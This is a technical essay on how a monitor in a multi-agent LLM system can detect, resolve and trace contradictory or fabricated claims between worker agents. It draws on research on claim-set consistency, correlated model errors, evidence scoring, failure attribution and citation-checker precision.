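A judge can overlook a claim's scope even when the claim states it. In an example from *Math Natural Language Inference* (2025), a mathematical statement began "In the nilpotent case", but models ignored these words and concluded that the statement contradicted a more general one. Storing the population or condition in its own field makes it harder to overlook.

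**Corrections.** Suppose Worker A later writes, "412 was the number screened; the trial enrolled 214." If the monitor only adds the new claim to the record, Worker A will appear to contradict itself. The monitor should mark the old claim as withdrawn and stop comparing new claims with it. But the writing agent copied 412 into the draft, which still conflicts with the correction, so the monitor should warn the writing agent.

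Extraction can also go wrong. Given the sentence "Worker A's figure of 412 is wrong", a poorly designed program might record that the agent who wrote it claimed the trial enrolled 412 patients, when that agent was denying it.

Whether two messages contradict each other can depend on how they are hedged. "The trial may have enrolled 412 patients" doesn't contradict "The trial enrolled 214 patients", but "The trial almost certainly enrolled 412 patients" clearly conflicts with it. Some comparison methods remove this distinction. *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty* (2025) uses a prompt that strips out phrases such as "It's likely" before it compares two answers. The prompt also treats "It is impossible" as a hedge to ignore, which would turn "It is impossible that the trial enrolled 412 patients" into a claim that it did. A monitor should keep the hedge with the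 claim and report a possible conflict when the wording is uncertain.

Two numbers can also differ without contradicting each other because one was rounded. One Wikipedia article valued the 5-cent subway fare of 1904 at 2 dollars in 2023 money, and another at 1.70 dollars. The annotators didn't count this as a contradiction, because the first figure may have been rounded. A program can allow for rounding by treating each number as a range. If 2 dollars was rounded to the nearest dollar, the original figure could be anything from 1.50 to 2.50, which includes 1.70.

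The same method would treat "about 400 patients" as compatible with 412 but not with 214. It should apply only to numbers that are probably rounded, because a program that accepted any difference of one unit would miss almost a quarter of the contradictions in WikiCollide.

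## Which contradictions go unnoticed?

Comparing claims in pairs detects a contradiction when one message gives 412 patients and another gives 214. It finds nothing when a conflict arises only from three claims taken together, when a worker leaves one of the figures out of its report, or when both workers report the same wrong figure.

### Claims that conflict only together

Suppose three workers report on the finances of a project, in thousands of dollars:

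- The budget is 100.
- Equipment costs 70.
- Staff cost 50.

Any two of these claims can be true together, since a budget of 100 covers either cost alone and the two costs don't conflict with each other. A program that compared the claims only in pairs would therefore report no conflict. But the two costs add up to 120, so if the project has to stay within its budget, at least one of the three claims is wrong.

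The three claims form a minimal conflicting set because they can't all be true together, but any two of them can. Adding "The project starts in May" would give a group of four that still conflicts but isn't minimal, because removing the start date leaves the conflict in place. The lead can tell from a minimal set which claims to look at, but not which of them is false.

*Global Consistency Repair for Natural-Language Claim Sets* (He, Kirschbaum and Kasiviswanathan, 2026) proves that checking claims in pairs can miss such conflicts, no matter how many claims they involve. The construction works like a scheduling problem. Five meetings take place at the same time in a building with four rooms, and for each of the ten pairs of meetings, a claim states that the two are in different rooms. The ten claims can't all be true, because that would take five rooms. But any nine can be true together,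 so even a program that checked every group of up to nine claims would miss the conflict.

Checking all the larger groups isn't practical either. There are 1.3 million groups of three among 200 claims, and over a billion groups of all sizes among just 30. Retrieval can also fail, because messages about a budget, a microscope and a salary may have little wording in common. A monitor would probably do better to collect all the claims about one project or trial and check them together.

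### How QXR searches for a conflict

He and colleagues' method, QXR, asks a language model whether groups of claims can all be true. It works in rounds:

1. The model judges the whole set. If it finds no conflict, the program stops.
2. If it finds one, the program searches for a minimal conflicting set.
3. The program removes one claim from that set and returns to the first step.

The search uses QuickXplain, a 2004 algorithm that repeatedly divides the claims in half. It includes one half in its checks while it searches the other, because the budget might be in one half and the costs in the other, and checking each half separately would miss the contradiction.

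Suppose there are eight messages, and numbers 1, 4 and 7 give the budget, the equipment cost and the staff cost. The search would go like this:

- Messages 5 to 8 have no conflict among themselves, so the conflict needs at least one of the first four.
- With 5 to 8 still in view, the program tests the first four. The conflict disappears without message 1 or message 4, so it keeps those two. It drops 2 and 3, which make no difference.
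- It then holds 1 and 4 fixed and searches 5 to 8. The conflict remains without 5 and 6, so both go after a single question. Message 7 turns out to be necessary and 8 doesn't.

If the conflict contains *k* of the *n* claims, the number of questions grows in proportion to

k × log n

Halving 30 claims until one is left takes about five steps, so finding a conflict among three claims takes roughly 15 yes-or-no questions, compared with 435 for checking every pair. No method could do much better, because 30 claims contain 4,060 possible groups of three and each answer can at best halve the possibilities. Finding the right group therefore takes at least 12 questions in the worst case.

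The total is higher if the set contains several conflicts, because each round usually finds only one. The advantage disappears when a conflict involves most of the claims, as in the room example.

QXR is designed to remove as few claims as possible. If it checks several groups in the same round, it prioritizes removing claims that appear in more than one conflict. Finding the smallest set of claims to remove can take impractically long, so the program uses a fast approximation that, for *m* conflicts, removes at most 1 + ln *m* times as many claims as necessary.

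### Does it work better than asking about everything at once?

He and colleagues built sets of about 30 claims, some of them contradictory, from two fact-checking collections, VitaminC and FEVER. They compared QXR with a single request in which the same model read the whole set and returned the largest group of claims that could all be true together. The table shows the share of valid claims that each method kept for five of the seven models.

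| Model | VitaminC: one request | VitaminC: QXR | FEVER: one request | FEVER: QXR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 62% | 96% | 90% | 95% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 57% | 97% | 98% | 96% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 73% | 99% | 82% | 98% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 93% | 100% | 98% | 98% |
| Mistral Large 2 | 60% | 98% | 78% | 99% |

With a single request, most models removed many claims that didn't contradict anything. Asking them to reason step by step or showing them examples didn't solve this. On FEVER, where the contradictions were often simpler, Claude Opus 4.6 did slightly better without QXR.

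The gain for Opus on VitaminC may be partly an artefact. Only 65% of the claims it kept in the single request counted as valid, whereas about 86% would have if it had kept every claim. The instructions required the full text of each claim, so some of its answers may have had the wrong format.

QXR kept more valid claims partly because it removed fewer claims overall, and it left some contradictions in place. With GPT-OSS-120B on VitaminC, the reported averages imply that about one contradiction in four remained, compared with one in ten after the single request, which matters for a monitor whose main job is to find conflicts. On a third collection, of retrieved passages supporting different answers to a question, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored slightly better overall with the single request than with QXR.

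The method's guarantees assume that the judge never makes a mistake and that adding a claim can't make a conflict disappear. The second assumption holds in formal logic but not always in messages. "The trial had 412 patients" and "the trial had 214 patients" seem to conflict until an agent explains in a third message that 412 people were screened. A program that tests the first two messages without the third could report a false contradiction.

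The first question in each round is the hardest, because the model has to notice a conflict somewhere in the whole set of claims. If it misses the conflict, the search never begins. A wrong answer later can send the search to the wrong claims, and the researchers asked each question only once.

The experiments don't show how well QXR finds conflicts like the budget example, because every planted contradiction in VitaminC involved just two claims. They also don't show that QXR keeps the true claims. When several equally small removals would restore consistency, the scoring accepted any of them, so a program could delete the correct figure from a pair without losing points. If two agents had repeated 412 and one had reported 214, removing the fewest claims would mean deleting 214, even if 214 was correct.

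### Facts that never reach the same reader

A group check can use only the claims it receives, and workers leave out most of what they read. Zhang and colleagues measured how often this hides a contradiction. In 11 legal due-diligence tasks, their agents read a company's documents and reported anything that might worry a buyer. The researchers had planted 73 conflicts by changing a number, such as annual revenue, in only some of the documents.

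They tested three models (GPT-5.6 Luna, GPT-6 Luna and Claude Haiku 5.5) under three delegation policies with similar spending. Without delegation, one agent read the documents and wrote the report. With optional delegation, the lead agent could read documents itself and could also create workers. With mandatory delegation, each worker received part of the documents, and the lead could read only what the workers sent.

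Each model did every task twice under each policy, which gave 438 chances per policy to find a conflict. A report counted as detecting a conflict only if it pointed out the discrepancy, called for someone to resolve it and compared the figures accurately.

| Share of planted conflicts | No delegation | Optional | Mandatory |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agents read both figures | 50.2% | 62.8% | 68.7% |
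| The workers' messages contained both | no workers | 12.8% | 24.4% |
| The lead had both | 50.2% | 54.8% | 24.4% |
| The final report contained both | 18.3% | 25.8% | 15.8% |
| The final report flagged the conflict | 16.2% | 24.2% | 13.2% |

Mandatory delegation led the agents to detect fewer contradictions even though they read more. They found both revenue figures in 301 cases, but the workers passed both on in only 106 (35.2%). A worker that sees only one revenue figure has no reason to think it unusual and may leave it out of a summary.

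When one worker had read both figures, systems with mandatory delegation detected the conflict in 34.2% of cases, compared with 22.5% for a single agent on the same conflicts. When the figures were split between workers, they detected it in 10.0% of cases, compared with 18.9% for a single agent.

Even when workers passed on both figures, the final report didn't always flag the conflict. It flagged 72% of conflicts when one worker had supplied both figures, but only 6 of 35 (17%) when the figures came from different workers. One likely reason is that a worker who has both figures can point out the difference, whereas a lead has to notice it across two reports.

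All three models had their highest detection rates when delegation was optional. Haiku created workers in every run, and its detection rate rose from 15.8% when it worked alone to 30.1%. The two GPT models created workers in fewer than half of their runs, and those workers' messages almost never contained both figures. The GPT leads mostly found the conflicts in documents they had read themselves, so their better results are weak evidence that delegation helps, though they do suggest that a lead should be able to open the sources.

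Mandatory delegation also divided the documents and kept the lead from reading them, so the experiment can't show how much each change contributed. It covered only numerical conflicts in one kind of task. Even a single agent that had read both figures missed most of the conflicts.

### What could a monitor gain from reading the sources?

Zhang and colleagues didn't test a monitor, but we can infer from their measurements how often one would have had both figures. Under mandatory delegation, a monitor that read only messages would have had both in 24.4% of cases, compared with 68.7% for one that also read every passage the workers had opened. The difference would have been greater under optional delegation (12.8% against 62.8%), because leads read many documents without sending a message about them.

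These are upper limits, since agents can have both figures without recognising the conflict. In the remaining 31% of cases under mandatory delegation, the agents never opened both sources, so no monitor that saw only their messages and what they read could have found the contradiction.

In the drug-trial example, Worker B might read a web page that gives the enrolment as 214 patients, but report only the drug's side effects. The messages would then contain just one enrolment figure, 412. A monitor that had saved the page could extract 214, enter it in the claim record with the page as its source, and ask the workers about the difference.

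Reading sources would also raise costs and cause more false alarms, because documents contain far more claims than summaries. A monitor could limit this by extracting only figures and dates about subjects mentioned in the messages. Asking workers to report key figures in fixed fields might also help, but the lead or the monitor would still have to compare them.

### Different models often make the same mistake

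If two agents both report that a trial enrolled 412 people when it enrolled 214, comparing their messages will not reveal the error. One agent may have copied the false claim from the other, or each may have arrived at it separately.

In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) used two public leaderboards of multiple-choice questions to measure how often two models that both answered a question wrongly chose the same wrong option. In *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, Ding (2026) compared GPT-4.1 with three Claude models on graduate-level science questions. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports a similar measure for legal questions.

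| Test | Same wrong answer | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|
| 71 models, questions with four options | 60% | 33% |
| 349 models, questions with up to ten options | 42% | 13% |
| GPT-4.1 and each of three Claude models | 50–71% | 27–38% |
| Models that failed a question on Colombian law | 87% | not given |

The GPT-4.1 comparison is small, with 12 to 15 shared errors per pair, and a few of its questions may have faulty answer keys. In the leaderboard tests, models from the same developer shared more errors, but so did more accurate models from different developers. More accurate models make fewer errors, but a second model's answers may be less likely to contradict the errors that remain.

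A monitor that uses a language model as a judge can also miss errors that the judge shares. When the leaderboard researchers used one model's answers to grade the others, the grader overrated less accurate models because it accepted wrong answers that matched its own.

A majority vote has the same weakness. On the Colombian law questions, a vote among 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, compared with 90.5% for the best single model, even though 98.4% of the questions were answered correctly by at least one model. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) tested 67 models from 21 providers. All of them failed on the same 5.2% of competition mathematics problems, 7.9% of programming tasks and 12.7% of science questions without answer options, so no vote among them could have produced a correct answer to those.

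The mathematics figure comes from only 17 problems, but it is more than twice the 2.3% that Chen's statistical model predicted from the correlations between pairs of models. All models seem to fail on some problems for a common reason. A team that measures only how often two models fail together could therefore underestimate how often a large group will fail together.

### How much is a second opinion worth?

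Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, use the term "false agreement" for two models accepting the same false claim. If the models wrongly accept false claims at rates p₁ and p₂, the rate of false agreement is

p₁p₂ + ρ √(p₁(1 − p₁) p₂(1 − p₂))

The first term is the rate for models that make errors independently. The second term adds the effect of ρ, the correlation between the models' errors, which is 0 when the errors are independent and 1 when the models always fail together.

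The same formula gives the chance that two workers both get a figure wrong. If each is wrong 10% of the time and their errors are independent, both are wrong in 1% of cases. This rises to 3.7% if their errors have a correlation of 0.3, which is close to what Gorbett and colleagues measured.

The monitor misses the workers' errors when their wrong figures match. If they match 60% of the time, about 2.6% of the figures the workers agree on are wrong. That is about six times the 0.4% expected if their errors were independent and matched a third of the time. A figure the workers agree on is still more likely to be right than one from a single report.

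Gorbett and colleagues had 15 open-weight models judge claims without reasoning first. On three of the sets of claims, typically 8% to 37% of the claims that two models both accepted were false. On simple factual statements, the share was below 3%.

Choosing models from different developers hardly reduced false agreement. In one comparison, it lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but false agreement fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. In another, false agreement rose slightly. Both comparisons used classifiers applied to the models' internal activity instead of their written answers. The gain was small because false agreement also depends on each model's accuracy, so the benefit of adding a different model can be lost if that model is less accurate.

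A monitor can expose some shared errors by asking each model about a claim and, separately, about its opposite. A model that accepts both "61 is smaller than 72" and "61 is larger than 72" must be wrong about one of them, and the monitor can detect this without knowing which statement is false. But if both models accept the false statement and reject the true one, their answers are consistent and the monitor finds no contradiction. Contradictory answers revealed between 30% and 78% of the false agreements in the models' written answers, depending on the collection, after the researchers corrected for a tendency to answer "yes".

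Correlated errors also limit panels of judges that look for contradictions. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, gave nine models from seven families 1,000 pairs of sentences from a natural language inference test. The number of independent votes that a panel is worth is

k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

where *k* is the number of judges and φ is the average correlation between their errors. With nine judges and a correlation of 0.39, the panel was worth 2.2 votes. With that correlation, even an unlimited number of judges would be worth only about 2.6.

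The panel's majority was right on 72.0% of the pairs, and the best single judge on 71.8%. When all nine judges gave the same verdict, it was right 90.9% of the time. All nine were wrong on 51 pairs, and about half of their verdicts on these pairs reported a contradiction that wasn't there, so a panel can agree on a false alarm as well as on a missed error. The judges would probably do better on plainer claims, because the test included many pairs on which people disagreed, and the correct label was the majority choice of 100 people.

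Models' errors also correlate on questions without fixed options. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini models, compared with typical values of 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters in earlier research.

Most of these experiments compared different models that worked separately. Workers in a team often run on the same model and may read the same web page, so their errors are likely to be even more similar. Ding asked GPT-4.1 each science question 50 times, and on 77% of the questions it gave the same answer at least 80% of the time. Almost half of those consistent answers were wrong. If five workers running on one model agree, they could easily all be making the same mistake.

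### Where agreement is stronger evidence

Agreement between models is more informative when their wrong answers tend to differ. In *LLMs as a Jury*, Liu (2026) had four models from different developers solve problems without seeing each other's work. All four gave the same wrong answer on none of 60 mathematics competition problems, 0.4% of problems in a larger mathematics collection, 3% of multiple-choice questions in graduate-level science, and 14% of multiple-choice questions across a broad mix of subjects.

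Like the mathematics answers, an enrolment figure has many possible wrong values, so two workers who invented one separately would be unlikely to choose the same number. But they may both make the same plausible mistake. If an article prominently states that 412 people were screened, any number of agents could mistake that for the number enrolled.

Invented references also tend to differ from one another. In *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models*, Topaz, Zhang and colleagues (2026) removed references from 69 biomedical passages and asked models without web search to supply them. The original references in 50 of these passages were fabricated. The models invented references in 55% of all responses, but the ones they invented for those 50 passages had almost nothing in common with the published fabrications, and only 0.1% of the identifiers matched.

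Naser (2026), in *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters*, asked ten models for references in four fields and checked them against three databases. About 58% of all the references were real, compared with 95.6% of the works that at least three models cited. Agreement is therefore fairly good evidence that a work exists when the models answer separately, but not when workers took the reference from the same search result.

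## Which of two conflicting messages should the system keep?

If both workers meant the final number of participants, at least one of 412 and 214 is wrong, but the contradiction doesn't show which. Both could be wrong, for instance if the trial enrolled 241 participants and Worker B swapped two digits.

A monitor that can open the article or the registry record should do that first. Sometimes it can't, because the article is behind a paywall or the sources themselves disagree, and then the system needs a rule. Suppose that 214 is correct. The common rules would treat the two messages like this:

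| Rule | Result in the example | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the latest | Keeps 214, because Worker B reported three minutes later | Would keep 412 if Worker A had finished last |
| Take a vote | Keeps 412 if the writing agent's copy counts | Treats copies as separate evidence |
| Ask an LLM judge | Depends on the model and the prompt | May give another verdict if the order changes |
| Weigh the evidence | Depends on the sources | A good source doesn't prevent a misreading |
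| Keep both and mark the dispute | Keeps 412 and 214 | Someone still has to decide |

Keeping the latest message makes sense for something that changes, such as a running count of patients. But a message's timestamp shows only when the agent finished writing it, so the rule should compare the dates the figures apply to. Taking a vote is risky even when no message copies another, because models often make the same mistakes. Jlassi and colleagues cite research in which judges' verdicts depended on the position and length of the candidate answers.

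### Scoring the evidence

Jlassi and colleagues' own method, the Conflict Resolution Tracer (November 2026), uses no language model to choose between claims. It's a program between the agents and their shared memory, and it gives each of two conflicting claims the score

(recency + evidence + reliability) / 3

Each part runs from 0 to 1:

- **Recency** starts at 1 and halves over a fixed period, by default every 24 hours.
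- **Evidence** is a value for the type of source, multiplied by its relevance. A database record gets 0.90, the output of a tool 0.85, a reference to a document 0.75 and an agent's bare statement 0.30. Evidence without a signature gets 0.10, so an agent can't simply say that a number came from a database. The signatures do much the same job as tool receipts.
- **Reliability** is the share of the agent's earlier claims in the same field that turned out to be right. A new agent starts at 0.5, and someone outside the system has to establish which claims were right.

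The program stores the confidence that an agent reports but ignores it in the score. Otherwise, an agent could win by sounding certain.

If the two claims' scores differ by at least 0.05, the program keeps the claim with the higher score and archives the other. If the scores are closer, it keeps both claims, leaving the older one active and marking the new one as pending.

In the drug-trial example, Worker A's claim is three minutes old when Worker B's arrives, so its recency is still 0.999. Assume that both workers are new and that all their evidence is fully relevant. Worker A cites an article, which gives

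(0.999 + 0.75 + 0.5) / 3 = 0.750

The outcome then depends on Worker B's evidence.

| Worker B's evidence | Worker B's score | Difference | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.600 | 0.150 | 412 stays |
| Output of a tool | 0.783 | 0.034 | Undecided: both stay, with 412 active |
| Database record | 0.800 | just over 0.05 | 214 replaces 412 |

In the first row, the program keeps the wrong figure. Worker A misread the article it cited, but its score includes full credit for the citation because the article is real. The second row is nearly a tie, but if 8 of Worker B's 10 earlier medical claims had been correct, Worker B would score 0.883 and the program would keep 214.

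The default settings also favour new claims heavily. Once Worker A's report was about 32 hours old, a bare statement from Worker B, with a score of 0.6, would replace it. After two days, the report's score would have fallen to 0.5. A trial's final enrolment doesn't become less true with age, so a monitor should use a much longer decay period for such facts or leave recency out.

### Fewer wrong overwrites, but fewer decisions

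Jlassi and colleagues used three collections to compare the program with keeping the latest claim. PHEME contains 1,950 cases from rumours on Twitter. QACC has 495 questions for which language models extracted answers from web sources, and MSM is an artificial agent memory with 3,456 cases. In a "wrong overwrite", the right value was among the claims but the rule chose another.

| | PHEME | QACC | MSM |
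|---|---|---|---|
| Cases decided: latest claim | 100% | 89% | 97% |
| Cases decided: Tracer | 74% | 21% | 58% |
| Decisions that were right: latest claim | 16.0% | 38.4% | 58.8% |
| Decisions that were right: Tracer | 17.7% | 42.2% | 69.2% |
| Wrong overwrites among decisions: latest claim | not measurable | 12.2% | 23.3% |
| Wrong overwrites among decisions: Tracer | not measurable | 3.9% | 12.7% |

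The drop in wrong overwrites was statistically significant on both collections where the researchers could measure it. The gain in correct decisions was significant only on MSM. On PHEME and QACC it could easily be due to chance (p = 0.20 and 0.48).

On QACC, the program avoided errors mostly by leaving questions undecided. The researchers had set recency and reliability to 0.5 for every claim in that collection, so only the evidence could distinguish them. A version that used only reliability, which gave every claim the same score, still decided 85 questions without a wrong overwrite, presumably because those cases had no conflict. Weighing the evidence let the program decide only 17 more. Of these, 7 were right, 4 were wrong overwrites, and in the other 6 no source had given the right answer.

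In more than half of the program's 102 decisions on QACC, none of the claims was correct, so no rule for choosing between them could have picked a correct one.

MSM better supports the claim that the score itself works. Past reliability was informative there, and wrong overwrites rose to 24.2% when the program used only the evidence. But the researchers could estimate reliability from cases with known answers, which a new team of agents wouldn't have.

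A system that has to answer every question would do better to keep the latest claim than to use the Tracer. When undecided cases count as failures, keeping the latest claim was right in 34% of all cases on QACC and 57% on MSM, compared with 9% and 40% for the Tracer. The Tracer is more useful where a wrong entry in memory does much more harm than an open question.

### Rules first, then a model

LatticeMind, the shared memory by Zhou and colleagues (August 2026), marks each entry as proposed, confirmed, contested or superseded. It uses a language model only after simpler checks. It first applies fixed rules to find mechanical conflicts, such as two tasks that each wait for the other, or two plans that book the same resource at the same time.

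A model then classifies the conflicts that the rules can't resolve. If one claim should override the other, the model compares the evidence, and the losing claim stays in memory, marked as contested or superseded. If two reasonable plans conflict, the system keeps both and plans again.

For software projects, LatticeMind first scores the evidence for conflicting claims. A code change gets 60 points, an observed configuration 45, a person's note 12 and an observation known to be outdated 4. A link to a recorded change in the code adds 40. A recorded code change therefore beats an unsupported note by 100 to 12, even if the note is newer. If the scores are equal, the newer claim wins, and an LLM judge decides only if that doesn't settle it.

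The main test used 75 questions from ConflictBank, a collection in which sources contradict each other. Three agents each read one source, and the researchers replaced names such as "authoritative source" with neutral labels.

| Method | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| LatticeMind | 97% |
| One agent reads all three sources | 63% |
| Majority vote | 61% |
| LLM judge | 60% |
| Debate | 45% |
| Merging the reports without resolving conflicts | 32% |

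All the methods used Qwen3-Max, so a stronger judge doesn't explain the gap between them. LatticeMind also didn't rely mainly on its rules, since it called the model to resolve a conflict 1.29 times per question on average. Making the model compare the evidence behind each claim before any agent writes an answer seems to matter. In a smaller test with 50 questions, accuracy fell from 96% to 82% without this step and to 84% without the rule-based checks, though the second drop was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.07).

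The model inferred a source's quality from its text, such as its citations or its description of itself, so it could overrate a false message that imitates an official record. The sources also appeared in the same order for every question, which could have helped or hurt a method that favours sources in a particular place in the order.

LatticeMind's advantage was smaller or absent in other tasks. On a noisy history of software changes, it scored 83%, compared with 70% for the best running summary. On histories rebuilt from a real project, it scored 51%, while a simple summary scored 61%. In calendar planning, debate and an LLM judge each solved 87% of 15 problems, and LatticeMind solved 80%.

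### Withdrawing what followed from a claim

Choosing 214 over 412 corrects one entry, but other agents may have relied on the old figure. Suppose the writing agent concluded from 412 that the trial was large enough to reveal rare side effects, and the lead then decided that no further safety search was necessary. Correcting the entry would leave both the conclusion and the decision unchanged.

Researchers worked on this problem long before language models. Jon Doyle described truth maintenance systems in 1979. According to *From Doyle to AGM* (2026), a survey of this field, such a system marks each belief as "in" or "out" and stores the beliefs that justify it. When a belief goes out, the system follows these links and withdraws whatever has lost its support. For example, a conclusion that rests on two trials can stay if only one of them is withdrawn.

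When a system that records the assumptions behind each claim finds a contradiction, it traces the conflicting claims back to their assumptions and withdraws as few of those as possible. The records don't show which assumption is false, so the system needs evidence or a rule to choose which to withdraw.

Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026, *PACMI*) applied the idea to agent memory. If a user moves from Sydney to San Francisco, their program marks the old address as superseded and flags restaurant suggestions based on it for verification. It keeps both records because someone may later ask where the user used to live.

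In a test of 300 questions about 100 small memories, each with six entries and one new fact, PACMI answered 99% correctly and the best alternative answered 90%. A method that rewrote old entries in place correctly answered only 42% of the questions about the past, which is a strong reason to archive a losing claim instead of overwriting it.

The evidence for tracing consequences is weaker. Without tracing, PACMI made 11 errors instead of 3, but the difference was not significant (p = 0.057). The memories were so small that the model usually saw the new fact anyway, so the benefit might be larger in a long project. The researchers also supplied the links between entries by hand. In a team of agents, the monitor would have to work out that the safety conclusion depended on 412, or the writing agent would have to say so.

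Recorded reasons can also reduce the checking needed. *Memories That Outlive Their Reasons* (2026) describes an agent memory that stores the basis for each verdict. This memory was nearly as safe as rechecking everything and needed 37% fewer verification calls, provided that the agent had recorded its reasons.

A later message doesn't necessarily invalidate an earlier one on the same topic. *TRACE* (2026) gives an example in which a later conversation about train travel doesn't invalidate an existing itinerary, but a change of destination can invalidate a recommendation tied to the old destination.

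### Finding the step where the error began

To correct the consequences, the system also has to know which step introduced the error. *AgentHallu* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested how well models can find that step, using 693 logs of agents at work, 443 of which led to a plausible but wrong result. The models had to find the earliest step whose correction would have made the final answer right.

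Gemini 2.5 Pro found the faulty step in 41.1% of the faulty logs and GPT-5 in 32.7%, compared with 8.7% for random guessing. Tool-use errors were the hardest to find, and the five commercial models found an average of 11.6% of them. GPT-5 did worse on longer logs, finding 40.3% of the faulty steps in logs of up to five steps but 23.9% in logs of eleven or more.

Showing GPT-5 one step at a time raised its accuracy at finding the faulty step from 32.7% to 42.7%, but used more than three times as many tokens. Both accuracy figures are probably lower than they would be in ordinary use, because Liu and colleagues removed the logs on which four LLM judges all agreed. People also find the task hard, and their first choices of the faulty step agreed 77.9% of the time.

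Newer models do somewhat better on Who&When, a similar benchmark that contains failed runs by teams of agents. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether several models could identify the step that caused the failure from the logs.

| Model | Short logs: right step | Long logs: right step | Long logs: right agent |
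|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 52% | 36% | 68% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 51% | 25% | 57% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 51% | 36% | 82% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 46% | 39% | 79% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 43% | 29% | 68% |

Judging by the percentages, there were only 28 cases with long logs, so small differences between models mean little. But the models named the right agent much more often than the right step. This is already useful, because a monitor could recheck the named agent's claims first.

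A model can also do better with less of the log. CoLFA (Luo, Ling and Fang, 2026) starts from the final result and works backwards through handovers between agents and through numbers or names that recur in earlier steps. It then gives the model the linked steps in detail and a short outline of the rest. On Who&When, this raised Claude Sonnet 5.5's accuracy from 28.3% with the whole log to 46.2%, with slightly fewer tokens.

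The models in that test also received the correct answer to the task, which a monitor normally doesn't have. Luo and colleagues withheld the answer in a test on a harder collection of logs, which averaged 156 steps each. Two smaller models found the faulty step in 22% and 24% of these cases with CoLFA, and in about 1% when they read the whole log at once.

Detecting that a log contains an error is also difficult. Qiu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *From Twisted Facts to Rogue Agents*, inserted errors into real agent logs and asked 14 models whether each log contained one. The best score was 72% in English and 65% in Chinese, compared with about 50% for guessing.

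Some high scores for finding the faulty step are weak evidence that a method works. Naagarajan and Streif (2026), in *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, studied sets of failures in which the step labelled as faulty was usually the last one. A rule that always chose the last step, without reading anything, was right 67% to 96% of the time. A false claim that other agents build on will usually enter much earlier, so developers should test methods on these early errors.

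A copied figure is easier to trace than most of these errors. The claim record already links the writing agent's 412 to Worker A's message, so no model has to search the log.

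## How should false alarms be weighed against missed errors?

When a monitor flags a figure, correcting it and withdrawing what other agents built on it takes work. If the flag was wrong, that work is wasted and may spoil a correct result. A stricter monitor misses fewer errors but raises more false alarms. The right balance depends on how common errors are and how much harm or wasted work each kind of mistake causes.

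### How many flags are right?

Suppose a monitor checks *N* citations and a share *b* of them, the base rate, is fabricated. With recall *r*, it flags *N* × *b* × *r* fabricated citations. With false positive rate *f*, it also flags *N* × (1 − *b*) × *f* genuine ones. Precision is the fabricated citations' share of all the flags, and *N* cancels out:

precision = b × r / (b × r + (1 − b) × f)

The table applies this to 10,000 citations and a checker with the recall (0.916) and false positive rate (0.161) that Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored on HALLMARK.

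| | 2% fabricated | 10% fabricated |
|---|---|---|
| Fabricated citations | 200 | 1,000 |
| Caught | 183 | 916 |
| Missed | 17 | 84 |
| Genuine citations | 9,800 | 9,000 |
| False alarms | 1,578 | 1,449 |
| Precision | 10% | 39% |

The checker is the same in both columns, but its flags are almost four times as likely to be right in the second because errors are more common there. Kim and colleagues calculate that the checker's precision would be 3% at a base rate of 0.5% and 71% at a base rate of 30%.

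A citation that passes the check is also more likely to be real. If 2% of all citations are fabricated, only 17 of the 8,239 unflagged citations (0.2%) are fabricated.

It is often easier to work with odds, the number of fabricated citations for each genuine one. A flag multiplies the odds by *r* / *f*:

odds after a flag = b / (1 − b) × r / f

At a base rate of 2%, the odds of an error are 1 to 49 before a flag. This checker's ratio of recall to false positive rate, *r* / *f*, is about 5.7, so the odds after a flag are 5.7 to 49, which again gives a precision of 10%. For half of the flags to be right, *r* / *f* would have to be 49, which at the same recall requires a false positive rate below 1.9%.

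A detector with a low false positive rate can still have low precision if it catches few fabricated references. In Kim and colleagues' main test, looking up only the DOI had the lowest false positive rate, 4.3%, of any system not built on their own program. But it caught so few fabricated references that its precision at a 2% base rate would be 9.4%, slightly worse than Claude Sonnet 4.6's.

### How common are fabricated citations?

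The largest audits cover published papers and preprints. In *Fabricated citations*, a letter to *The Lancet*, Topaz, Roguin and Gupta (2026) audited 97.1 million references in biomedical papers from 2023 to early 2026 and found 4,046 fabricated ones, or about one in 24,000. The share of papers with at least one fabricated reference is much higher and is growing quickly, from one in 2,828 in 2023 to one in 277 in the first seven weeks of 2026.

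Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, examined 111 million references in four collections. They searched for each title in large indexes and counted the references they couldn't match. Some real works also fail such a search, so the researchers subtracted the share that had failed before language models came into wide use. In August 2025, the remainder was 0.21% of references on bioRxiv (biology preprints), 0.27% in PubMed Central (biomedical journals), 0.39% on arXiv and 1.91% on SSRN (mostly social science and law). They project 146,932 hallucinated citations for 2025.

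Both audits cover PubMed Central, yet Zhao and colleagues' rate for it is about 20 times the rate implied by Topaz and colleagues' *Lancet* figures for late 2025. Badalova and Mayr point out that Topaz and colleagues started from identifiers, while Zhao and colleagues started from titles. Topaz and colleagues checked only references with a PubMed identifier, which excluded 23% of references. A paper that doesn't exist has no identifier of its own, so an invented reference could enter their audit only if it carried another paper's identifier. They also didn't measure recall. Their figure is therefore better read as a minimum.

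The formula for precision needs a rate per reference, but many reports give a rate per paper. If each reference is fabricated with probability *p*, independently of the others, a paper with *n* references contains at least one fabricated reference with probability

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

The arXiv preprints had about 30 references each, so a rate of 0.39% per reference would affect 11% of papers. Using 11% in the formula by mistake would put the precision of the checker described above at 41% instead of the correct 2%.

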